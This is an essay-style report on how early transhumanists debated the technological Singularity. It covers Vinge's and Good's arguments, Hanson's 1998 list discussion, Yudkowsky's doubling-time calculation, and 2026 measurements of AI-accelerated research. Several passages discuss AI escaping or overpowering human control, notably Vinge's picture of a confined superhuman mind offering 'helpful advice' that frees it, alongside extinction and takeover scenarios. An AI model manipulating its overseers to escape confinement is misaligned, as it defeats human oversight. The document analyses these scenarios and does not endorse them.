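# The Singularity in early transhumanist debate: a gift to humanity or a demand for sacrifice

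## What the Singularity meant to the extropians

The technological Singularity is a predicted event in which greater-than-human intelligence comes into existence and changes the world faster, or further, than people can follow. In the 1990s the idea drew unusual interest from the extropians, a small circle of transhumanists who argued by e-mail. (Transhumanists hold that people may and should use technology to go beyond human biological limits.) Many extropians thought they might live to see the Singularity, but they disagreed about what humanity would have to give up for it. Some expected a superhuman intelligence to give long life, wealth and larger minds to everyone who wanted them. Others expected humanity to lose its livelihoods, control over its own affairs, and possibly its existence, and at least one contributor said he was ready to accept even extinction.

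### Good's argument and Vinge's essay

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good set out the argument on which most of the later debate rests. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the century ended. But he did not show that each improvement would come as easily as the last, and he mentioned the problem of control only in passing.

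Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, took up the argument. According to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he first published on the Singularity in a January 1983 opinion piece for *Omni* magazine. The extropians argued over the version he presented ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In that paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage and accepted the runaway it described, but complained that Good had stopped short of its worst consequences. He wrote that the machine Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

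Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four routes to such intelligence. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent. A large network might "wake up" together with its users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

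The routes differ in who becomes superhuman, which matters a good deal for what people might have to give up. A thinking computer would be a separate being, and people would depend on how it chose to treat them. On the other routes, some people would become superhuman themselves, and the worry is what would happen to everyone else. Vinge grouped networks and interfaces together as "intelligence amplification" and thought this was very likely easier than building a mind from scratch, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans.

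Vinge based his date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he still stood by that range in his 2003 notes, which appear in the reprint of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). In *Excerpts from The Spike*, by the writer Damien Broderick, Vinge tells an audience with a smile about fans who wanted a more precise date, formed a "2014 Club" and settled on 13 May.

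Vinge used an analogy with evolution to explain the speed of the change. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Minds that ran such experiments at much higher speeds would differ from humans roughly as much as humans differ from the lower animals. Vinge acknowledged that he had only analogies for what would follow, and these suggest a large change without specifying its rate.

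Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants expected computers to match the raw power of a brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. If so, the hardware of the day might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. But Vinge thought that if the Singularity was possible, nobody could stop it, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a government that forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first.

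Vinge also doubted that people could keep a superhuman mind safely locked up. He compared it to a person confined to a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also happened to set them free. Vinge called a mind like this, human-like but faster, weakly superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind, and he pointed out that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might still never arrive at a human insight. He was no more hopeful about building rules into the machine, since rules strict enough to be safe would also make it less capable, and competitors would prefer machines without them.

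In the same pages, Vinge also described a hopeful outcome. He imagined a willing servant with a thousand times a person's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have nearly all its time free. The universe would be "filled with benevolent gods", and one of his own wishes might be to become one of them. He ended this part of the essay by comparing the Singularity to an avalanche. People could not prevent it, but they would be the ones to set it off, and some ways of starting it might do less harm than others.

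### The circle around *Extropy*

The extropians began with two graduate students in California. Max More, born Max O'Connor in Britain, had studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. According to The Observer (1995), while there he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, a firm that freezes its clients after death in the hope that later medicine will revive them. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate on personal identity and met Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow. Bell coined "extropy" in January 1988. In *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, he explained that he wanted a word for movement towards greater information and that "negentropy" already had a narrow technical sense, so he built a new word from roots that mean roughly "out of" and "disorder".

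More and Bell published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. More once typed 1989 by mistake, and in *Re: H. G. Wells* (More 2000) he thanked the list member who corrected him. According to Reboil's wiki page *Extropy*, seventeen issues appeared up to 1996, after which the editors planned to continue on the web. The Extropy Institute, the non-profit that More and Bell founded, dated its e-mail list to 1991. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* dates the institute's own founding to 1990, while other accounts give 1992.

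According to *The Subculture*, the extropians had grown from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred by the time of the Institute, and some of them changed their names, as More had, and greeted one another with a handshake that ended with both arms flung upwards. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) later called the wider transhumanist movement of those years "fractious" and "quasi-utopian", and both descriptions are fair.

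The members did share a creed. Extropy Institute's *New address/phone, info update*, from August 1998, names six values: Boundless Improvement, Self-Transformation, Self-Ownership, Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. Two of these are libertarian: self-ownership, the idea that a person's body and life belong to that person alone, and spontaneous order, the idea that societies arrange themselves best through voluntary dealings without a central planner. Boundless improvement and self-transformation point towards longer life and enhanced minds.

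These commitments could easily divide a group over the Singularity. Most extropians wanted to live for centuries and also distrusted all concentrated power, so they had strong reasons both to welcome a mind that could cure ageing and to fear its power.

### Hanson's discussion of 1998

By the late 1990s the Singularity had been discussed in thousands of conversations, but Robin Hanson, an economist on the Extropians list, thought these ranged too widely to test anything, so he organised a more disciplined one. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied to them, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 he, the commentators and anyone else who wanted to join debated the idea openly on the list. The web magazine *Extropy Online* then published the comments and replies with a selection of the list posts.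 Announcing the publication that November, Chislenko (1998) called the Singularity a very interesting and highly controversial extropian concept, and repeated a description of it as "a black hole in the Extropian worldview".

The thirteen were Gregory Benford, David Brin, Damien Broderick, Nick Bostrom, Alexander Chislenko, Hanson, Peter McCluskey, Max More, Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson had also invited the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Good, but none of them contributed a comment. Neither did Gunther Stent, whose forecast of an end to progress Vinge had used as his picture of a future without a Singularity. The comments are an excellent record of what people in and around the extropian circle believed, but they are much less useful as a sample of expert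 opinion in 1998, because most of the people who answered were already gripped by the idea.

### One word for several events

Much of the argument was about what the word meant. The word predates Vinge. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Vinge thought von Neumann was still describing ordinary progress. Vinge himself considered the superhuman mind essential, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

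Others on the list defined the Singularity by what humans could not predict. In 1997 Dan Clemmensen, a regular contributor, said that he used the word as Vinge did, for the point in the future past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom (1997), in *Re: Black Goo*, objected that this definition makes the Singularity relative to the observer. If Bostrom could make a meaningful prediction about the far future of intelligence, then no Singularity would occur for him, even if computing power grew explosively.

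In his 1998 comment, Bostrom, a philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association that year, distinguished three claims about the Singularity: that progress will become extremely fast (verticality), that minds much more capable than human ones will appear (superintelligence), and that nobody can know what the world will be like afterwards (unpredictability). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but a person can accept any of them without the others. If the first two came true and the third did not, people could say either that there had been no Singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was mistaken about it. Bostrom regarded this choice as purely verbal, but he thought people needed to settle it before they could argue about anything else.

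He had a more substantial complaint about the claim that the future beyond the Singularity is completely unpredictable. The claim is very strong, since it rules out knowledge that nobody has yet tried to get. Anybody who really believed it would have no reason to steer the Singularity towards a good outcome, because they could not anticipate the effects of anything they did. They could not call the Singularity a gift or a catastrophe either, since both are predictions about what comes after it.

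Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, had distinguished a different set of three meanings of the Singularity, which Broderick reported in his own comment. In a transcension, people turn into something entirely different and unknowable, by enhancing themselves or by uploading, which means copying the working structure of a brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. An inflexion point is the steepest part of an S-shaped curve, after which progress begins to slow. A prediction wall, or horizon, is a date beyond which the world becomes too strange to foresee. Sandberg considered the transcension the most dangerous of these ideas, partly because it easily turns into religion.

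His scheme only partly overlaps with Bostrom's. His prediction wall is close to Bostrom's unpredictability. But a transcension is mainly a change in people themselves, which none of Bostrom's three claims requires, and an inflexion point allows for an upheaval that later settles down. Of two people who said they expected the Singularity, one might therefore picture a hectic few decades with human beings still recognisable at the end, and the other the replacement of humanity by something else.

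Other proposals followed. McCluskey wanted to drop the word because its mathematical overtones encouraged people to think that something would become infinite, and he suggested "the transcendence" instead. Chislenko preferred "Concept Horizon", More expected a surge rather than a Singularity, and Yudkowsky defined the event by runaway positive feedback, with smarter minds building smarter minds. Vinge agreed with McCluskey that nothing need become infinite. He had meant a comparison with general relativity, where a singularity is the point where a smooth and simple model breaks down.

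Under this pressure, Vinge reduced his claim to two sentences. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) held that superhuman intelligence seems a plausible outcome if technical progress continues for some years more, and that its existence would bring forms of progress qualitatively less understandable than past advances. This is much milder than his 1993 essay, in which he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He now called it plausible, and "less understandable" allows for partial understanding, although he admitted in his replies that his intuition still favoured the stronger version. Neither sentence mentions speed or whether people would fare well, and Vinge stressed that his two points left the form of the posthuman world entirely open.

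Hanson was exasperated. About half an hour after forwarding the summary to the list, he wrote that he had been wrong to think Vinge had a concept specific enough for a focused discussion. Hanson was interested in the timing, which Vinge had just moved out of the definition and into a set of scenarios.

Those scenarios do, however, affect how much people would have to sacrifice. In a hard takeoff, the passage from human-level to far superhuman intelligence takes hours to months. In a soft takeoff, it takes decades, perhaps more than a century. Vinge thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff arising from finely distributed computer systems. The second most likely, in his view, was a future with no Singularity, in which programmers never learn to manage the complexity of their software. He hoped for a soft takeoff, which he considered much safer because people would have time to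 plan and correct mistakes.

People never settled on one meaning of "Singularity". A later philosophical critique, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, defines any such hypothesis by three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this acceleration will break the continuity of human history. This definition does not include the superhuman mind that was essential for Vinge. AISafety.info, which writes introductions to AI safety, notes that people have used the term inconsistently and that the AI alignment community no longer uses it much.

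### What it might cost

The useful question is whether the Singularity would come to everyone as a gift or would require somebody to sacrifice something, and if so, what. The extropians and their critics had five kinds of loss in mind. It helps to consider each separately, because an argument that rules out one often doesn't rule out the others.

Human extinction is the plainest sacrifice the Singularity might require. Vinge listed it as a possibility, and a machine would only have to be indifferent, not hostile, to cause it. Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that he did not know whether a Singularity improves the species that brings it about or takes that species apart for spare atoms.

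Loss of identity is subtler, because people may get exactly what they asked for. Chislenko observed that change beyond recognition, even for the better, looks a lot like destruction, and he called it "death forward". His remedy was to think of oneself as a process rather than a fixed thing. Vinge found the same difficulty in immortality. He could imagine living for a thousand years, or even ten thousand, but to live for a billion he would have to become something much greater than himself. He did not object to this, and remarked only that the goal was not quite what it had once seemed.

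People might also survive, recognisably themselves, but lose their independence. Vinge suspected that some outcomes were more frightening than physical extinction. His example was a world in which human-level minds serve as components in larger systems, some of them with a single-minded dedication that would put a person of his own day in a mental hospital. For a group that had written self-ownership into its principles, even a thoroughly benevolent superintelligence could mean a serious loss, because they would still have a master.

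Economic loss would probably begin before the Singularity. Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work until only a small and shrinking elite did truly productive labour. He counted this "true technological unemployment" among the signs that the Singularity was approaching. Sandberg asked whether new technology spreads between groups and countries quickly enough to offset the lead of whoever gets it first. Unlike extinction, such losses could fall on some people while others grew rich.

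Finally, disaster could strike on the way to the Singularity, before anyone had benefited from it. Vinge's worst case was an arms race between two states with rival projects for superhuman power. The equivalent of decades of espionage would be squeezed into the last few hours, and human judgement would give way to some very destructive goal. Clemmensen worried more about weapons that might arrive before superhuman minds did, in particular a designed "evil goo", presumably of self-copying machines. He proposed trying to bring about the Singularity before anybody learned to make the goo.

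## Whether self-improvement would produce a sudden event

People could bargain over most of these losses if they had time. Workers whose trades disappeared over thirty years could retrain or vote for compensation. Governments could negotiate an end to an arms race, and anyone who feared for their identity could wait to see how the first uploads fared. If the change took a weekend, nobody could do any of this, and people would have to accept whatever terms the first superhuman mind or its builders offered. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that human institutions were not designed for decisions at that pace, and that a fast enough change leaves no time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error".

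Good's argument doesn't settle how fast the change would be. His sequence of ever better machines could take an afternoon or three centuries, depending on how long each step takes compared with the one before. The extropians argued about this more carefully than about almost anything else to do with the Singularity.

### Yudkowsky's doubling times

The boldest case for a sudden event came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught programmer who was seventeen when he published his essay "Staring Into The Singularity". He announced it on the list that November and recommended it to "all humans on the planet Earth" (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Sites*). Two years later, Hanson quoted its central passage on the list and called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

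The passage starts from Moore's law, which Yudkowsky took to mean that computer performance doubles every couple of years. Human researchers achieve that rate with brains that never get any faster. If they kept it up, he reckoned, computers would match the human brain around 2035. Suppose that such computers then take over the research. They need two years to double their own speed, just as people did. But now they think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and so on:

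2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Computing speed would become infinite after four years, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Another version of the argument, which the blogger Papworth copied from Yudkowsky's website, gives a date of 2021. That date depends heavily on a guess about the brain's raw processing power.

The first doubling takes two of the four years. After three doublings, which take three and a half years, the computers are only eight times as fast as at the start, and all the remaining doublings happen in the last six months. So even on Yudkowsky's figures, people would have a few years to notice what was happening, followed by a few months in which they could do almost nothing about it.

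The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. The following arithmetic drops that assumption and is this report's addition to the extropians' argument. Suppose each doubling takes r times as much work as the one before. Because the machines also work twice as fast each time, each doubling takes r/2 times as long as the last, and the nth takes 2 × (r/2)ⁿ⁻¹ years. If r is below 2, these times shrink and add up to 2/(1 − r/2) years. If r is 2 or more, they don't shrink, and there is no runaway.

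| r | Length of the first four doublings, in years | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 2, 1.9, 1.81, 1.71 | 16 years | 40 years |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | no limit |
| 2.5 | 2, 2.5, 3.13, 3.91 | 67 years | no limit |

If r is 1, the result is Yudkowsky's. If r is 1.5, the process still runs away but takes twice as long. At 2, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, and the machines continue Moore's law at the old rate. A critic therefore has to argue that research gets harder fast enough to offset the machines' extra speed. But a value of r just below 2 doesn't help a believer much, since a runaway that takes forty years is hardly sudden. There is also no reason for r to stay fixed. It might be low while easy improvements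 remain and rise once the machines have used them up.

Within three hours of Hanson's criticism, Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation as an introduction to positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He said that "Recursive Moore's Law" did not describe a plausible situation, because nothing justified assuming that the old doubling time would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as people. But he still thought the calculation erred on the side of caution, since it ignored nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), quantum computing and, above all, any improvement in the quality of thought. A more intelligent computer might have better ideas, rather than just reach the same ones sooner.

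Yudkowsky called it a "least-case argument". He argued that once minds can speed themselves up, nobody is entitled to assume that change will come at a comfortable human pace. Many people would expect that pace even if they accepted that the world might become unrecognisable over a billion years. His argument is right, but it does not establish what the pace would be, as the table shows.

He based his own estimate on confidence in his abilities, which gave Hanson nothing to check. Given computing power equal to one human brain and "the assistance of a Manhattan Project", he thought he could build an intelligence with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He said he believed in the Singularity because he thought he could personally bring it about.

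### Horizon and Transcend

In his comment for Hanson's 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky divided the Singularity into two stages. "Horizon" would begin with the first person or machine to exceed human ability in at least one field. Progress would accelerate, wealth would increase unevenly, society would start to break apart, and nanotechnology would create the danger of a war even more insane than nuclear annihilation. He thought this stage could last a generation. "Transcend" would begin when somebody completed a seed AI, a program built to improve itself, which might be far less capable than a person at first. Each improvement would then help the program make the next, entirely in software, and he thought the whole process could take a fraction of a second.

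During Horizon, smarter minds build better technology, which produces smarter minds, and the speed of this loop depends on laboratories, factories and customers. A seed AI can rewrite its own code without any of them, so most objections from economics apply to Horizon. They apply to Transcend only if a program can't improve itself much by rewriting its code on the hardware it already has, and in 1998 nobody had evidence about that either way. Yudkowsky's doubling times describe the slower loop, because somebody has to manufacture each new generation of chips. Even if every step of his calculation is correct, it gives no reason to expect a takeoff in under a second.

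### Would improvement get harder?

Hanson thought that people who expected an explosion were picturing a single engineer whose task was to make itself 1% smarter. If the task stays equally hard while the engineer gets smarter, its intelligence goes to infinity in finite time. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. Teachers teach the most valuable concepts early, and the value of further schooling eventually falls off. Factory workers get better with practice, but more and more slowly. Average IQ scores rose a great deal over the twentieth century without accelerating. For decades, better computers had made engineers more effective without speeding up Moore's law, because the design tasks also got harder.

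The most relevant example, chip design, suggests a value of r close to 2. Damien Sullivan also pointed to chip design when he objected on the list to Yudkowsky's picture of progress by "constant, unenhanced minds". Engineers already used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next. This loop was running in 1998 and had produced steady exponential growth. Sullivan expected computers to take over the last part of the work, inventing ideas, but when he asked whether this would make growth explosive, he answered "I don't see why."

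Yudkowsky had a good reply, though he gave it in full only ten years later, in the post *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He imagined Intel's engineers with much slower or much faster computers on their desks, and guessed that the doubling time would change from eighteen months to nineteen or seventeen, because computing power was not what limited them. If so, the history of Moore's law is little evidence about r, since faster chips never sped up the slowest part of the work, the engineers' own thinking. Faster chips would speed up that thinking if the engineers themselves ran on them.

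That post belongs to a long debate in 2008, in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". They began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools might suddenly become so good that it could enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of happening. Yudkowsky answered that the company would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal or human brains. Neither persuaded the other. In *New report*, Yudkowsky later announced a more formal treatment and named the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability a mind gains when it uses its present ability to improve itself. The number r is a crude measure of the same thing.

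Chislenko was suspicious of the curve. He recalled that people had once extrapolated population growth, then energy consumption, then expansion into space, and that each curve had flattened or looked likely to. In his view, people always picked a quantity that was about to peak, because it was the most exciting trend of the day. He and his son had once calculated when the boy would be as tall as an average giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Chislenko also doubted that more computing power alone would produce more intelligence. If people could already model a small insect, a millionfold increase in memory and speed over forty years would give them "a lot of very fast insects" unless somebody also found better design methods.

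Vinge granted the point about fashions but thought that computing was a special case. Powerful hardware was plausibly connected to superhuman minds, while population and energy had no particular connection to them, so people had a reason other than excitement to watch hardware. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about the giraffe, but it doesn't answer the one about insects, which Vinge took seriously.

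### Would faster thinking mean faster growth?

Hanson considered timing the central issue. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that humanity's descendants might do almost anything in a billion years. He found the Singularity radical because of the claim that much of this would happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Vinge had supported this claim with a comparison to evolution, in which minds that run faster simulations make faster progress. Hanson read this as a claim that rates of progress increase with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much effect on the rate of progress.

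Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that processor speed might still matter alongside other causes. He suggested that computers might not yet have crossed the threshold of power at which they would make a difference. If computing power kept growing as it had, computers would do most of the world's thinking within a few decades, and later thousands, millions or billions of times more than humanity. If their methods were as good as people's, they might solve problems proportionally faster.

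Hanson granted all of this for the sake of argument, but pointed out that it still gave a doubling time of about two years. This is a strong reply because it shows how much depends on the feedback. An economy that doubled every two years would be extraordinary by historical standards, but people would still have months or years to react to each change. Anything faster would require the doubling time itself to shrink.

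Economists also distinguish between a higher level of output and a higher rate of growth, and Hanson thought that the singularitarian argument confused them. If calculation becomes cheaper, output rises once, and growth then continues at its previous rate. He accepted that larger economies might grow faster, but this had been happening for millennia, so the historical trend already included it.

This argument rules out rapid growth from a single improvement in intelligence. It is weaker against a series of improvements in which each one produces the next, because many one-time jumps in quick succession are rapid growth. To rule out such a series, Hanson needs his other argument, that the easy gains run out.

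Hanson also objected to the doubling calculation itself. If hardware progress depends on how much thinking humanity does in total, it should have accelerated as the population tripled after 1930, and it had not. If it depends only on the thinking devoted to computer research, twice as many researchers should halve the doubling time, and Hanson didn't believe they would. But adding researchers is less useful than making them faster. A team twice the size duplicates work and holds more meetings, and it can't start the second step of a problem before finishing the first. A researcher who thinks twice as fast avoids these problems. Hanson's comparison probably understates the value of speed, though it is fair to Yudkowsky's wording, which doesn't distinguish speed from quantity.

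Another list member, John Clark, argued that an AI would also escape the slowness of biological inheritance, because it could build what it learned directly into its own design. Hanson agreed that this suggested faster change, all else being equal, but asked how much faster and whether all else was equal. In a reply to Yudkowsky, Hanson said he would be content with a consensus that Vinge had never supported his claims with a coherent analysis, if Vinge could not or would not defend them. Yudkowsky thought Vinge was correct but agreed that his idea was too abstract to test.

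### More's "Surge"

Max More had no doubt that people would eventually build AI of human ability, but he doubted that it would then rapidly make itself more intelligent, as Vinge expected. He pointed out that human cognitive scientists had not yet managed to raise human intelligence, and he saw no reason why machines of the same ability should do better. A very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and its speed would not make it more imaginative. He expected a few such minds to make little difference to the world, and millions working together to produce swift improvements but no radical break. He thought a large increase in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

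More also argued that a superintelligence would change the world slowly, even if it appeared overnight. It would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, and it would have to work with slower machines. Businesses had used computers for decades before a clear gain in productivity appeared, because they first had to reorganise their work around them. More therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", though he acknowledged that he might be wrong.

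In his direct reply to this, Vinge only referred More to his comparison with evolution. He gave a stronger answer to Gregory Benford, the physicist and novelist, who had also argued that superhuman minds would depend on everybody else for physical necessities. Vinge thought it plausible that they would soon have their own infrastructure.

If they did, slow human institutions would no longer hold them back. More had allowed for this by making an exception for a world that already had advanced nanotechnology and robots, and Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop nanotechnology quickly. The disagreement is therefore about how long a superhuman mind would need human factories and human customers. More is very convincing about the first years, when it would have nothing else, but he gives much less reason to think that the dependence would last.

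Physical limits would remain in any case. Yudkowsky had asked what happens when computers do the research. In December 1999 Ken Clements answered by reminding the list that what doubles is the number of instructions per second people can buy for a given amount of money. Eventually, he thought, the cost would consist mostly of the time it takes to move atoms into position, which the speed of light limits. "Getting atoms from that next-door galaxy will take a while," he wrote. This limit rules out infinite computing power, which the Singularity did not require, but it still allows a thousandfold increase.

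### Sudden for whom?

Sullivan's more unusual reason for calm was that he thought superhuman minds already existed in the form of companies. In one of the posts by Finney and colleagues, he observed that no single person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, but firms produced both. A chief executive has a human mind but bases decisions on a superhuman amount of earlier work by other people. He argued that language, money, writing and law had made this possible, and that as far as superhuman beings were concerned "the Singularity happened already".

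The analogy between a firm and a self-improving mind holds up to a point. A firm can divide a problem among thousands of people, but they still think at ordinary speed, and the firm cannot redesign their brains. A mind that could alter its own parts could change how it thinks in a way no company has been able to.

But Sullivan also noticed that people can learn little about what they stand to lose from the speed of growth. He imagined human beings dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist observed only a modest rise in national income. This would not be sudden by Hanson's measures, but individual people would still cease to exist. A slow Singularity gives people valuable time to object, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep anything.

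Michael Lorrey thought that how sudden the Singularity seemed would depend on the observer. People who became more intelligent along with their machines would see further ahead, so the Singularity would keep receding like a horizon. Only those who stayed behind would find the world incomprehensible. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human might well see it this way, but he was concerned about whether someone who had changed that much would still be the same person.

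### Vinge's bets

On 15 September 1998, Vinge ranked the possible outcomes by likelihood, though he remarked that it was really foolish to bet. He put a very hard takeoff first and no Singularity second. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", in which people and machines gradually merge into a kind of global organism. He expected Metaman to bring a very gentle takeoff, and recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference who figured that it had happened centuries ago. He thought amplification might develop slowly at first and then explosively.

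Oddly, the fastest outcome and the complete absence of one take the first two places. Vinge explains that both depend on software. In his reply to More, he imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why the Singularity had obviously been impossible. They would cite "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which states that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Each doubling of hardware would then add the same fixed amount of useful ability instead of multiplying it. If such machines did their own research, the intervals between doublings would shrink, but too slowly to add up to a finite total, so their ability would never become infinite. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, but used it to make the same point as Chislenko's example of fast insects.

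He also suggested judging which outcome was more likely by how programmers built their largest systems. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if they continued to engineer these systems piece by piece, but the Singularity was more likely if they turned to methods that resembled biology and the most powerful systems became unpredictable in the way animals are. The large neural networks of 2026, which people train instead of writing line by line, fit the description of biological methods much better.

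Mitchell Porter closed the September discussion by announcing that he had listed the possible outcomes of the Singularity and flipped a coin to discover what would actually happen. It was a fair comment. Everyone had argued from analogies because no AI was yet doing research that they could measure.

### What the evidence looked like in 2026

That had changed by 2026, when AI companies were using their own models to help build the next ones. Earlier in the year, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that progress might be speeding up but that it was too early to tell. Mythos, a strong new model from Anthropic, was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in the computing power used for training might explain it.

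Anthropic had set a threshold to watch for, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the company said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold, and invited outsiders to check. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI, spent eleven weeks doing so and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

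METR looked at the scores of Anthropic's models, including three unreleased ones, on an index that combines many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the cause was not a faster increase in training compute, the explanation Todd had thought possible. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

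The loop Good described exists, at least in a weak form, but the size of its effect is much less certain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the tests used tasks with clear answers, which research problems often lack. Outsiders can't check the reasoning either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors.

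People were also still in charge of the work. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's caution that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. In Yudkowsky's terms this is Horizon, with human researchers taking part in the process, and it is very little evidence of what a program could do by rewriting itself alone.

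The harder question is whether progress will keep accelerating. METR's data show one increase in its pace, which is consistent with both Hanson's one-time improvement and the beginning of a runaway. Researchers could distinguish the two only by seeing whether the pace doubles again, and how soon.

There are some hints that self-improvement might produce a sudden event. METR found that AI's share of the acceleration had grown over time, and saw no significant bottleneck in the coming year. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported that it made them about twelve times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model a few months before. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. But if they are even roughly right, they raise a problem for anyone who expects an explosion, because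 staff who worked twelve times as fast had helped to produce progress that was only about twice as fast. Some of the gain may not have reached the test scores yet. The rest must have been lost between each person's work and the finished model, much as More would have predicted.

The evidence for other companies is thinner. *2027*, a post on the personal blog therandomarchivist, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", and reports that in November OpenAI rated one of its models High for self-improvement. Neither statement measures how much faster research had become.

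Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, written in September before METR's assessment appeared, Naam calculated that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expected very rapid progress but no explosion, and admitted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI. After the assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, by a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement was less than a year away, though he said bottlenecks might still appear.

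METR's result doesn't refute Naam, because feedback can add a lot to progress and still die out. If each improvement leads to another half its size, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, or twice the original improvement. Mowshowitz's extrapolation works only if later improvements are as large or as quick as earlier ones, which Hanson disputed in 1998. Since then, the pace of research at one company has roughly doubled in about a year, and AI seems to be the main reason. That is still far slower than a hard takeoff, which would take hours or months.

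Rodriguez points out that each new model already arrives sooner than the last and is then used to develop its successor, so researchers have less time to check whether it is safe before they rely on it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was by then asking the whole industry to slow down.

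## The case that the Singularity is a gift

A sudden Singularity would worry people much less if it took away nothing they wanted to keep. Several extropians believed something close to this. They expected superhuman minds to end death, disease, scarcity and drudgery, and thought nobody should miss any of these. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky (2002) also tried to show that nobody need get bored afterwards. If they were right, people would not have to sacrifice anything they valued, however suddenly the Singularity came.

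### Death without special cases

Yudkowsky argued for this most passionately in "Staring Into The Singularity", the 1996 essay that also contains his doubling calculation. His announcement promised readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. In a later version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he wrote that he had had enough of dictatorships, torture chambers, disease, old age and world hunger, that none of it was necessary, and that people could put an end to it. In the passage that Papworth copied, Yudkowsky gave his date of 2021 and added, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner."

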